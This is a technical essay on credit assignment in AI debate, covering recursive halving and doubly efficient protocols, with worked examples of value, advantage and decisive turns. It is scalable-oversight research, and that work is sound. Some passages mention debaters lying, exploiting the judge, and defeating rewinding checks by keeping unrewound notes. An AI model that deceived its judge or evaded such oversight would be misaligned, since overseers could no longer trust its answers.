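# Localizing the decisive step in recursive and doubly efficient debate

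## Debate, the single verdict, and what counts as a decisive step

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily find or check. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a weaker judge, whose verdict determines each system's training reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced, and training from human feedback relies on this. On harder questions they cannot, because a flaw can be too subtle for them to notice. A second AI system rewarded for exposing the flaw may then point it out, and the first can reply if the criticism is wrong.

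In the simplest form of debate, both debaters see the question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. A turn is one message by one debater. The judge, a human or a model standing in for one, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum because one debater's win is the other's loss. After training, the system can answer without a debate, so the exchange serves mainly to produce the training reward.

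Debate depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. Their theoretical support is an analogy with complexity theory, in which a polynomial-time algorithm replaces the human judge. The algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question. It can settle problems in the class NP by checking a single proposed solution. If it judges a debate of polynomially many turns between two perfect players, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

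The paper's example of a short debate is about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies, "Bali is out since your passport won't arrive in time." Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. After four turns, a dispute about two destinations and everything that might bear on them has narrowed to how fast a passport office works. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they no longer expect to change the judge's mind. The judge's own certainty is a poor guide to when to stop, because the judge might have forgotten about the passport and felt sure of Bali after the second turn, then felt sure of Alaska after the third.

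Many relevant facts never come up in this debate, such as Bali's nicer beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. Debaters also may not change their answers. If Alice responded to Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. A debate between strong players follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, and that path is evidence about the whole tree. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter announcement under the same title, describes debaters moving to ever simpler factual disputes until they reach a claim the judge can assess directly.

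In the basic game, the dispute narrows only if the debaters play well enough to narrow it. Other designs have rules that require narrowing. In a recursive debate, the debaters repeatedly split the disputed claim into smaller supporting claims, called subclaims, and continue on one of them until they reach a leaf, a subclaim small enough for the judge to check directly. One version halves a disputed computation until a single elementary step remains. Doubly efficient debate also limits effort. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, and the judge does far less work than the disputed computation would take. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the judge is a program called the verifier. The first debater's expected payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts, and the second debater's is one minus that probability.

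In free-text debate, by contrast, the debaters write ordinary prose, the judge reads all of it, and no rule narrows the dispute to one item. Researchers have begun to train language models on such debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes the results as promising, though the problem of debaters exploiting the judge remains unsolved. Recursive and doubly efficient protocols reduce the judge's work. Whether they also help training find the move that won or lost the debate is a separate question, and stating it precisely requires some concepts from reinforcement learning.

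### One reward for every turn

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of a player's moves deserve reward or blame for the final result. Irving and colleagues encounter it when they consider a variant of debate in which a separate agent makes each statement and the judge scores the statements one by one. They observe that an amateur can easily tell who won a game of Go but has trouble telling which moves were mistakes, even with a record of the whole game. In standard debate, the judge gives feedback on the game as a whole, so the training algorithm, rather than the judge, has to work out which turns were good or bad.

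The usual algorithms for training language models on rewards belong to a family called policy gradients. A policy is the model regarded as a rule for choosing actions: given the transcript so far, s, it assigns a probability π(a | s) to every possible next turn a. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks the update into two factors. One is the gradient of the turn's log-probability, which is the direction in which to move the model's parameters θ so that the turn becomes more likely. The other is a number that scores how things went. If the number is positive, the update makes the turn more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. In a debate with one reward R at the end, the simplest version of the update for one debater is

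Δθ ∝ Σₜ (R − b) ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

where t runs over that debater's turns and b is a baseline, for instance the average reward over a batch of debates. The factor R − b has no index t, so it is the same for every turn. (It is also the same for every token, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time, because a turn's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.) Subtracting the baseline makes the update less noisy and leaves its expected direction unchanged. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, notes that a baseline of this kind does nothing to tell one action from another.

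Current training runs share this feature. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one Google model play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who attacks the solution. Alice's reward is the fraction r of the judge's sampled votes that go to her, and Bob's is 1 − r. In the variant where Alice also writes a rebuttal, it receives the same reward as her solution.

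Suppose that in the holiday debate Bali really is the better destination, but Bob doesn't think of the expedited passport service and uses the fourth turn to say that Bali has nicer beaches. The judge, still worried about the passport, decides for Alice. If a win is worth 1, a loss 0, and the baseline is 0.5, both of Bob's turns get the multiplier −0.5. The update therefore makes him less likely to name Bali, even though it was the correct answer and the strongest reply to Alaska, and only his remark about beaches deserved the penalty. Both of Alice's turns get +0.5, including her choice of the inferior destination. In self-play, one set of weights plays both sides, so all four adjustments apply to the same network.

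The unfair credit averages out over many debates. Suppose Bob wins 75 of every 100 debates after answering Alaska with Bali, and 60 of every 100 averaged over all the replies his policy might give at that point. The Bali turn then receives +0.5 seventy-five times and −0.5 twenty-five times, for an average of +0.25, compared with +0.10 for Bob's replies in general, so training will come to favour it. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) make the general point in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the gradient estimate is unbiased, but its variance grows with the length of the episode because the effects of earlier and later actions obscure the effect of any single one.

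Using a single verdict therefore requires more debates, which is a serious burden if humans have to judge them. Zhang puts the signal-to-noise ratio for each action in a 100-turn task with one win-or-lose reward at roughly a hundredth of that in a single-turn task. Debates are usually much shorter than 100 turns. However, free text hardly ever produces the same position twice, so the averaging has to work across debates that are only similar.

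### Value, advantage and the decisive turn

To say which turn mattered, one needs a measure of how things stood before and after it. The value V(s) of a position s is the result that a player can expect from that point on. If Q(s, a) is the expected result after making turn a in position s, the advantage of the turn is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

which Schulman and colleagues read as how much better or worse the action is than the policy's default behaviour. In a debate no reward arrives before the end, and a turn simply adds its text to the transcript. The advantage of a turn is therefore the change in value that it causes.

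Here are invented values for the debate that Bob lost. Each is Bob's chance of winning if both debaters keep their current policies.

| Turn | Bob's chance before | Bob's chance after | Advantage for the speaker | Multiplier from the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice: Alaska | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 | +0.50 |
| 2. Bob: Bali | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.15 | −0.50 |
| 3. Alice: the passport | 0.75 | 0.30 | +0.45 | +0.50 |
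| 4. Bob: the beaches | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.25 | −0.50 |

The verdict lowers Bob's value by a final 0.05. From Bob's side, the five changes are +0.10, +0.15, −0.45, −0.25 and −0.05, which add up to −0.50. Changes in value form a telescoping sum, so they always add up to the final result minus the starting value. With a baseline equal to the starting value, the single-verdict update therefore multiplies each of Bob's turns by the total of all the changes in the debate, including those from Alice's turns and the judge's wavering. Using the advantage instead would multiply each turn by only its own change. Schulman and colleagues report that this choice gives almost the lowest variance possible, but the true advantages are unknown, so a training run has to estimate them.

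The decisive turn is the one where the value of the position switches from favoring one player to favoring the other. If it switches more than once, the last switch settles the result. In the table, the decisive turn is turn 3, the passport objection, which takes Bob from a likely win to a likely loss. Bob could have recovered, but his current policy finds the right reply only some of the time.

If we instead measure value by best play, and the judge always gives the same verdict on the same transcript, every position is won for one side and lost for the other. Irving and colleagues point out that if the judge can rank pairs of destinations, Alice wins only by opening with the best one. Her opening with Alaska therefore put Bob in a winning position, and he kept it by naming Bali. Alice's passport objection didn't change this, because Bob had a winning reply. He lost the winning position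 at turn 4 by talking about beaches. The transcript and verdict are the same as before, but the decisive turn is now Bob's turn 4 instead of Alice's turn 3.

Both measures have counterparts in chess. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied human moves in positions with at most six pieces, all of which computers have solved. They count a move as a blunder if it worsens the result the player could get under best play by both sides. They also describe a softer notion, which they leave out of their analysis. When two moves both preserve a draw, but one sets the opponent a harder problem and leads to more mistakes in practice, choosing the other is a kind of blunder. Alice's passport objection is like the move that sets the harder problem, because it is worth 0.45 against this opponent but nothing against a perfect one.

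The two measures also differ in which turns they can identify as decisive. Value under best play already reflects the best turn available to the player to move, so no turn can raise it for the speaker, and a decisive turn is always a mistake. Under current policies, a decisive turn may also be a skillful one by the winner.

Theorems about debate mostly concern best play, but a training run can only use its current policies, which keep changing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a value function normally learns from what the current policy does, so its targets shift whenever the policy does. Once Bob has learned to mention the expedited service nearly every time, the passport objection barely lowers his chances of winning. If he then loses through a rare lapse at turn 4, turn 4 is the losing step whether value is measured under best play or under the current policies.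 Early in training, the two measures can differ widely. Zhang makes the wider point that a different continuation policy defines a different quantity, and that these quantities should not all be called "credit" without specifying which one is meant.

### Three senses of "local"

Irving and colleagues give another example, in which the debate narrows much further than the holiday debate. Two debaters argue over a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice claims that the proof is wrong and that its first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they disagree about only a single inference, whose premises both accept but whose conclusion Alice denies. A judge with basic mathematical knowledge can see, without understanding the terms, that the conclusion follows.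 Because Alice committed at the start to the location of the first flaw, she cannot avoid losing by rejecting one statement after another.

One can call the outcome of such a debate local and mean any of three things.

- **Local check:** the judge examines one small item. Here it is one inference, out of thousands of pages.
- **Local fault:** the verdict identifies one false item. Here it is Alice's denial that the conclusion follows.
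- **Local credit:** the training signal reaches the move that decided the result. Under best play Alice's losing move was the accusation against Lemma 23.8, made at the very start, while the judge caught the error at the end. An update with one final reward would push down both turns, and every turn of Alice's in between, by the same multiplier.

A protocol can have a local check without having a local fault, and a local fault may occur many turns away from the move that lost the debate. The protocols and training runs below therefore need three separate tests. Local credit also depends on whether "decided" means decided under best play or under the debaters' policies at the time.

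## Halving a computation until one step remains

The simplest rule that forces a dispute to narrow is to keep halving it. Irving and colleagues describe how an argument that seems irreducibly long because it runs in sequence becomes a short debate if one debater states the intermediate result at the halfway point and the debate then continues in only one half. Their example is counting the primes up to a huge number x. Alice states the count up to x and the count up to x/2. If the total is wrong, her count for at least one of the two halves is wrong, and Bob names that half. Alice splits that range again, and they repeat this until the range contains a single number. The judge does some subtraction along the way and tests one number for primality at the end.

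Those debaters had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* applies halving to any deterministic computation and works out how much computation this takes when the honest debater has to run in polynomial time. The paper treats this result as a warm-up for harder cases. Every claim in the protocol is plainly true or false, so it is a good first test of whether a local check also means a local fault and local credit.

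### The protocol

The debaters and the judge share an input x and the code of a machine M, which stops after T steps. A configuration is a complete snapshot of the machine between two steps, including its memory, and takes up space S. During a step, M may query an oracle, a black box that represents human judgement and always gives the same answer to the same question. Each configuration therefore has exactly one successor. Debater A claims that M ends in a certain configuration, and debater B disputes it.

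Every round begins with a claim by A that M gets from a start configuration z to an end configuration z′ in t steps. In the first round, z is the input and t equals T. The round then goes as follows:

1. A states a middle configuration a, which M supposedly reaches from z after t/2 steps.
2. B says which half is false, the one from z to a or the one from a to z′.
3. The debate continues on the half that B accused, with t/2 steps in place of t.

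After about log₂ T rounds, a single step remains. The judge checks that every configuration A stated is a valid one and that the remaining step is what M would really do. If both checks succeed, A wins. (As printed, the paper's protocol swaps the halves in its last instruction and sends the debate into the half that B did not accuse. The proof needs the accused half.)

Suppose a machine starts at 0 and adds 2 eight times. It ends at 16, but A claims 17. If B chooses correctly, the debate runs like this:

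| Round | Claim in dispute | A's middle value | First half | Second half | B accuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 becomes 17 in eight steps | 8 after four steps | 0 to 8, true | 8 to 17, false | second half |
| 2 | 8 becomes 17 in four steps | 13 after six steps | 8 to 13, false | 13 to 17, true | first half |
| 3 | 8 becomes 13 in two steps | 10 after five steps | 8 to 10, true | 10 to 13, false | second half |

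The judge now only has to check whether the machine turns 10 into 13. The judge adds 2 to 10, gets 12, and rules for B.

A half is true if the machine, started at the first value, would arrive at the second. The half from 13 to 17 in round two is therefore true, even though the machine never reaches 13 on its real run. Under this definition, A can confine its error to one of the eight steps.

### Why the honest debater wins, and what it costs

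If A's claim is true, A can run the machine once, keep a record, and always state the real middle configuration. Both halves are then true, so the last step is true whichever half B accuses each time.

If A's claim is false, no middle configuration can make both halves true, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. B can run the machine for t/2 steps from z and again from a, find a false half, and challenge it. The next round then starts from a false claim, and by induction so does every round until the judge checks a single false step. Extra computing power doesn't help A. In the example, the claim of 17 is 1 too high, and A can only choose how to split that error between the halves, whose errors always add up to 1 and so can't both be zero. A middle value of 8 puts the whole error in the second half, and 9 puts it in the first. With 10, the first half is 2 too high and the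 second is 1 too low.

Theorem 5.1 of the paper states that any yes-or-no question a machine can decide in time T and space S has a protocol of this kind. The honest debater needs time O(T log T), and the judge needs time O(S log T) and asks the oracle only a constant number of questions. (The O means "at most a fixed multiple of".) The honest debater wins every time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

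The debaters' figure comes from running the machine, which A does once. B re-runs both halves in each round, which takes T steps in the first round, T/2 in the second and T/4 in the third, for a total below 2T. The factor log T is the time needed to simulate one step, since the position in the machine's memory takes about log T bits to write down. The judge reads about log T configurations of size S and simulates one step. A computation of 2²⁰ steps, a little over a million, takes twenty rounds, and the judge reads about twenty configurations and checks one step. Reading whole configurations takes a long time if the machine uses a lot of memory, and a protocol in which B challenges one entry in a full transcript avoids it.

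The number of oracle questions matters most for training, because a real person has to answer each one the judge asks. When a debater consults the oracle, it predicts what a person would say from what it has already learned. If the task is to draft a long contract and each oracle question is about a single passage, a training debate needs at most one human judgement, however long the contract is.

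The protocol clearly has a local check. When A loses on a false step, it also has a local fault.

### What a loss tells B

The paper proves that the honest side has a winning strategy and concludes that the outcome should be an honest model "if training succeeds". It does not work out which choices the verdict would reinforce during training. The credit analysis from here on applies the definitions of value and advantage to the paper's protocol and is not one of the paper's results.

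Suppose B accuses the right half in round one and the wrong half in round two. The remaining claim is that 13 becomes 17 in two steps, which is true. A says the value after seven steps is 15. Both remaining steps, 13 to 15 and 15 to 17, are correct, so whichever one B accuses in round three, the judge checks a correct step and A wins with the wrong answer.

The judge has learned that one step is correct. B may have made a wrong choice in any of the three rounds, or no wrong choice at all, because A might have been telling the truth from the start, in which case B could not have won.

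To compare the verdict with the advantage of each choice, take a B at the start of training that picks halves at random, and keep A's strategy fixed. B's three choices lead to eight possible last steps, of which only the step from 10 to 13 is false. B therefore wins one debate in eight. With that average as the baseline, the debate B has just lost looks like this:

| B's choice | Position afterwards under best play | B's chance of winning, before and after | Advantage | Multiplier from the verdict |
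|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: 8 to 17 (false) | still won for B | 1/8, 1/4 | +1/8 | −1/8 |
| Round 2: 13 to 17 (true) | lost for B | 1/4, 0 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| Round 3: either half (both true) | lost for B | 0, 0 | 0 | −1/8 |

The verdict penalises a correct choice, a mistake and an irrelevant choice equally. Round two is the decisive turn in this example by either measure of value, but the final step contains nothing that identifies it.

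The update also usually makes B's first choice less likely when that choice is correct. If B guesses the other two choices, it still loses three debates in four, and each loss has this effect. In the one debate in four that B wins, the multiplier is +7/8, which raises the average to +1/8, the true advantage.

B's wins are more informative. If A tells the truth whenever it defends a true claim, B can reach a false step only by choosing correctly in every round. A win therefore shows that all of B's choices were right, and B is rewarded for each one. At first, though, B hardly ever wins.

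### How rarely a beginner finds the false step

If one of T steps is false, a B that guesses wins one debate in T, which is less than one in a million for the computation of 2²⁰ steps. Even a B that picks the right half nine times out of ten wins only about 12 percent of twenty-round debates, because it has to be right in every round. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the general probability that guessing wins as 1/q^d for d rounds with q subclaims each, where halving is the case q = 2.

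A also has little incentive to be honest while B is guessing. A wins seven debates in eight if it claims 17, and all eight if it says 16 and defends that answer truthfully. The advantage of honesty is therefore 1/8 of a win per debate, and it approaches a full win only as B improves.

If B guesses, the judge does no better than by checking one of the eight steps at random. Random checks work better on some other computations. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate relies on two equally able models, one of which is truthful, and they construct protocols with a single prover. Some of these protocols work for robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. A liar then has to falsify many answers to change the result, and a few spot checks are likely to hit one. The adding machine is not robust, because one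 false step in eight changes the answer, and a random check will probably miss that step. For such a computation, the judge depends on a B that has learned to search for the false step.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that B will learn. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) criticise debate theory in general, which mostly analyses the game for a known judge and ignores how the debaters learn to play it well. They prove that learning can fail, using a small repeated debate about one yes-or-no question. The first debater proposes an answer with one supporting argument, and the second makes one reply. If the argument is weak, the reply alone determines the verdict: one reply refutes a wrong answer and the other lets it stand. The first debater keeps using the same combination of answer and argument until it loses. It starts with the wrong answer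 and the weak argument with probability 1/4. If its opponent then always gives the reply that lets the answer stand, it never changes its answer, so the expected number of wrong answers is at least a quarter of all rounds.

Something similar can happen with halving. If B always accuses the first half, in round one it will follow A from 0 to 8, where every step is true, so the answer 17 will win every time.

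In Lechner and colleagues' example, the harmless reply even counts as optimal by the usual standard, because in the worst case the second debater loses every round whatever it does. They propose scoring debaters by regret instead, which excludes the second debater's losses in rounds where the first had a correct answer and an irrefutable argument for it. With this objective, the expected total number of wrong answers in their example is at most 1.5. In the halving protocol, regret would remove B's penalty for losing to a true claim. But computing regret during training would require knowing which of A's claims were true, and the verdict doesn't provide that information.

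### What a loss tells A

When A loses, the judge has caught a false step that A asserted. Under best play, though, A made its mistake earlier in the debate.

Once A opens with 17, no later values can save it, so 8, 13 and 10 didn't make its position any worse. But A can also lose after a correct opening. Suppose it says 16 and then gives 9 as the value after four steps. The claim that 0 becomes 9 is 1 too high, and the claim that 9 becomes 16 is 1 too low, so B can accuse either half. If B accuses the second, A may continue truthfully with 13 after six steps and 15 after seven, but it still loses because the judge ends up checking the false claim that 15 becomes 16. A lost by saying 9, but the update also makes it less likely to answer 16.

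The false step can even be identical in the two cases. Suppose A opens with 16, correctly says 8 after four steps, and then says 13 after six and 10 after five, as in the first table. B accuses the same halves as before, and the judge checks the same step from 10 to 13. The two debates differ only in the opening answer. A lost one because of the opening answer and the other, where the opening was right, because of the 13. With a common baseline, all of A's turns in both debates get the same negative multiplier.

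Over many debates, the correct opening should earn A more reward, but only if A usually defends it well. If A opens with the correct answer, 16, and then gives one false middle value, at least two of the eight steps are false, one too high and one too low. A B that guesses then catches A in at least one debate in four. If A opens with 17 and defends it carefully, the same B catches A in only one debate in eight. An A that defends 16 clumsily and 17 carefully would therefore get more reward for the wrong answer at first.

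In the theorem's setup, A also always argues for "yes" instead of choosing its answer. If the true answer is "no", A has lost before its first turn, and the penalty applies to turns that could not have changed the outcome.

### When both sides state the middle value

The protocol may require too little of B, which only ever points at a half. Systems that settle disputes about computations on blockchains use a more symmetrical form of halving. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* by Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), a network that can check only very small computations judges disputes between someone paid to do a large computation and someone who challenges the result. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a referee that guides two parties through a binary search, using short fingerprints of the machine's states, to find a step before which they agree and after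 which they disagree. The referee then carries out that step itself.

In such a game, whichever side loses has committed to a false step, so the verdict locates a fault, but not necessarily the turn that lost the game. In the adding example, B could also state values and claim the correct result, 16. Both sides say 8 after four steps. After six steps A says 13, and B carelessly agrees. Both say 15 after seven. They now disagree only about the last step, which A says gives 17 and B says gives 16. The referee adds 2 to 15 and rules for A, although B's losing turn was agreeing to 13.

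The referee has found that B's step from 15 to 16 is false. But 16 is the right answer, and B's mistake was accepting 13 two turns earlier. Training B against the step the referee found would push it away from the only correct number in the dispute.

### Getting labels by running the machine again

Anyone who can run the machine can find the decisive turn. In the debate that B lost under the original protocol, running the machine from 0 for four steps gives 8, so the first half was true and B was right to accuse the second. Running it from 8 for two steps gives 12, but A had said 13, so B should have accused the first half in round two. Checking both halves in all three rounds takes 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 machine steps, and less than 2T in general. The proof assigns this same work to an honest B.

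Finding only the decisive turn can take less computation. One can start from the correct last step and check the larger claims that contained it, from smallest to largest, until one is false. Here the two-step claim from 13 to 17 is true and the four-step claim from 8 to 17 is false, so B went wrong in round two. This check takes six machine steps. With twenty rounds, finding a mistake takes two machine steps if it was in the last round and about two million if it was in the first. Unfortunately, beginners lose mostly through early mistakes. Of the seven ways to lose to A's 17, four begin with the wrong choice in round one.

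But a single run of T steps would have shown that the answer is 16 without any debate. Labelling every round thus takes up to twice as many steps as settling the question directly, and far more than the judge's budget of O(S log T) allows. If the steps are questions to people, labelling could take up to 2T human judgements, whereas the verdict takes one. A model could predict the people's answers instead, but then the labels would be only as good as its predictions. Re-running makes sense mainly for practising on computations short enough to run in full, to prepare for disputes over longer ones.

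Planted errors would be another source of labels. In the blockchain system of Teutsch and Reitwießner, the protocol occasionally forces the party doing the computation to submit a wrong result, so that checkers have a reason to look for errors. A trainer could do the same for B by running a computation once, falsifying one step, and letting a script play A's side. The trainer would then know the correct half in every round and could reward each of B's choices separately. However, B would be practising against the trainer's errors, and a trained A might make errors of a different kind.

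## Writing out the whole computation and challenging one step

In the halving protocol, debater B has to choose correctly in every round, and a loss doesn't show which choice was wrong. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* also contains a protocol that gives B only one choice. Debater A writes out the entire computation, B names one step in it, and the judge checks that step.

A's transcript is too long for the judge to read in full, so this protocol needs an extra rule called cross-examination. The rule lets the judge read selected parts of the transcript, and lets the judge and both debaters question independent copies of either debater. The copies can't communicate, so a liar has to give consistent answers without knowing what the other copies were asked. With language models, this can be done by running several copies or, more efficiently, by querying the same model after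 removing earlier messages from its context. For debaters with unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions an exponential-time algorithm can check.

A similar technique for questioning a single AI model shows more clearly why independence helps. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) have the model compute a long message without sending it. To read each bit, the judge restores the model to its state just after that computation and asks for the bit. The model's answer can't depend on which other bits the judge has requested, so the model does no better than if it had fixed the whole message in advance. This guarantee fails if the model can keep notes in storage that the judge does not rewind.

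### One transcript and one pointer

The transcript of a computation with T steps is a string of T bits. Bit number t is what the machine writes in step t, and the last bit is its answer. Each bit depends on a few others, namely those the machine reads in order to compute it. An ordinary step reads only a fixed number of bits. A step that asks the oracle for a human judgement reads the whole question, which may be up to l bits long. The debate then goes as follows:

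1. A writes a string of T bits, supposedly the true transcript.
2. B names one step t and lists the positions of the bits it depends on.
3. The judge reads those bits, carries out step t on them, and compares the result with what A wrote. If they match, A wins. Otherwise B wins.

The judge thus tests a step against A's own earlier entries, without needing to know the true run of the machine.

If A's answer is correct, A can write out the true transcript, and no challenge will succeed. If the answer is wrong, at least one bit in A's transcript does not follow from the bits it depends on. B can find such a bit by running the machine once and comparing the true transcript with A's. The first bit where they differ must be an error, because the bits it depends on come earlier and are all correct.

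By Theorem 5.3 of the paper, the honest debater needs time O(T log T), and the judge needs time O(l log T) and a constant number of oracle questions, where l is the length of a single question. The judge's time no longer grows with the machine's memory, as it did in the halving protocol, so a computation that uses a lot of memory adds little to the judge's time.

The same protocol works when A has to find a solution as well as defend it. In Theorem 7.1, A first states a proposed solution w, such as a plan with a justification for each part. A then writes out the computation that checks w, for B to challenge. The judge's workload stays the same. The theorem counts the honest debater's time only after it has w, so it excludes the time spent finding w.

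### How many bits the judge reads

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the cost of judging by the number of bits the judge must inspect. They describe the computation as a circuit of simple gates, each with at most two inputs. A writes down the value of every gate, and B names one gate. The judge reads B's pointer, the value A gave for that gate, and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this comes to at most

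log₂ s + 3

bits. With about a million gates the judge reads 23 bits, and 20 of them are B's pointer. Everyone knows how the circuit is wired, so the judge doesn't have to rely on B for a list of the relevant positions. B can also point to the output gate if its value contradicts A's claim.

A recursive debate about the same circuit can require the judge to read more bits. The debaters can start at the output gate and take turns choosing one of its inputs, then one of that gate's inputs, until they reach a bit of the original input. The judge has to read the whole path, so the number of bits is the depth of the circuit plus one. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, that is 1,001 bits instead of 23. The judge reads fewer bits in the recursive version when the circuit is very shallow.

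The same trick can reduce the judge's work in other debates. Suppose the original judge is a program that reads a long debate from beginning to end. After the debate, A writes out the program's computation on the transcript, and B challenges one gate of it. A new judge then checks only that gate. Using this construction, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the input in bits. They give a figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. That figure is log₂ n, roughly the minimum for any function that depends on all its input bits. With their construction, the judge reads somewhat more for larger circuits, such as 43 bits for one with a trillion gates.

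These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge whose rules everyone can write down as a circuit, which excludes a person reading a free-text debate. The paper leaves open whether the count stays logarithmic when the debaters have limited computing power or the judge is a large language model.

### Credit for the challenger

B now makes one decision per debate, which removes the difficulty it had with halving. A deterministic check always gives the same result for a given transcript and step, so the reward R after B names step t equals Q(s, t), the expected result of that choice in position s. If the baseline is V(s), B's average result on this transcript, the multiplier R − V(s) is exactly the advantage of naming t.

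A trainer can estimate V(s) by letting B challenge the same transcript several times. If the transcript contains no false step, every challenge fails, so V(s) and every multiplier are 0, and B no longer gets a penalty for losing to a true claim. However, each extra challenge requires another check, and if the challenged step uses the oracle, a human must make another judgement.

If B guesses, it is no more likely to find a single false step than it was with halving, because it now chooses one pointer of log₂ T bits instead of making log₂ T choices between halves. But B can check each step separately against the few entries that step depends on. A model that can recognise a bad addition can therefore find the error without first learning which half of a long computation to distrust.

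### Credit inside A's turn

A also has only one turn, but that turn contains T steps, so the problem is now to assign credit among those steps. The earlier machine starts at 0 and adds 2 eight times. Suppose A writes 2, 4, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17, so that its answer is 17 instead of 16. Six of the eight values differ from the true run, but only the third step is false, because each later step correctly adds 2 to the value before it.

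If B names the third step, the judge reads 4 and 7, sees that 4 + 2 is 6, and rules for B. With a baseline of 0.5, the verdict alone gives every step a multiplier of −0.5. A trainer who also used B's pointer could penalise only the step the judge had found to be false:

| Step | A writes | True value | Follows from A's previous value? | Multiplier from the verdict | Multiplier using the pointer |
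|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | yes | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | yes | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | no | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | yes | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 11 | 10 | yes | −0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 13 | 12 | yes | −0.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 15 | 14 | yes | −0.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 17 | 16 | yes | −0.5 | 0 |

The ordinary update makes A less likely to write 9 after 7, even though that is correct addition. Using the pointer avoids this and requires no extra work, because B has already written it and the judge has already checked the step.

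A failed challenge is much less useful. If B names step 5, the judge reads 9 and 11, finds the addition correct, and rules for A. The judge has learned only that step 5 is correct, but the verdict rewards all eight steps, including the false one.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* compares its protocols to process-based feedback, which supervises a system's reasoning directly instead of only its final result. Usually, someone labels each step, so a computation with T steps takes T judgements. In this debate, B selects one step for the judge to label. The paper's training method still rewards the debaters based on who wins the whole game, so using B's selection to assign credit within A's turn would be an addition to that method.

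Such an addition would penalise the right step in this example if A works through the computation before reporting the result. Before the third step, A could still have written a transcript that no challenge would defeat, but after writing 7 it no longer could. The third step is therefore decisive under best play, and it is also the step the judge marks.

But if A commits to the answer 17 and then writes the steps to support it, it lost when it committed to the answer. A must put the false addition in some step, and penalising the error in the third step may only teach A to move it to the sixth. The theorem's setup also fixes A's answer in advance, since A always argues for "yes". The same problem can arise when A proposes a solution. If A chooses a bad plan and then falsifies one line of the check to make the plan pass, the judge catches the false line, but A lost by choosing the plan.

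Several false steps make the marking less reliable even without a prior commitment. Suppose A writes 2, 4, 7, 9, 11, 13, 14, 16. The third step adds 3 instead of 2 and the seventh adds 1, so the errors cancel and the answer is right. B wins by naming either one. Under best play, A lost at the third step, but if B names the seventh, the seventh is penalized. A rule requiring B to name the first false step would fix this, but the judge would have to check all the earlier steps to enforce it.

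Even a B that guesses at random assigns blame correctly on average. It finds each false step with probability 1/8, and each false step lowers A's chance of winning by 1/8. If A loses one point whenever the judge marks a step, the average penalty for writing a false step equals the resulting drop in A's chance of winning against this opponent. But in seven out of eight debates with a single false step, the judge doesn't mark it, so A learns slowly from this signal.

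### When people give different answers

So far, the oracle has always given the same answer to the same question, but people's answers vary. We can model a human judgement as picking a person at random and asking them, so that each question has a probability of "yes" instead of a fixed answer. The paper's main theorem, Theorem 6.2, covers this case.

A can no longer write the whole transcript in advance, because the computation now contains chance events and A could choose the outcomes it likes. The debate therefore proceeds one step at a time:

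1. A states the probability p̂ that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far.
2. A asks a separate copy of B for a random number between 0 and 1, and B asks a separate copy of A for another. They add the two and drop the whole-number part. The result is uniformly random as long as one of them is honest.
3. If the result is at most p̂, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. B either lets the debate continue or aborts it.

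If B aborts, the judge samples human answers to that one question and rules against A if their average differs too much from p̂. If B never aborts, the last bit decides the debate.

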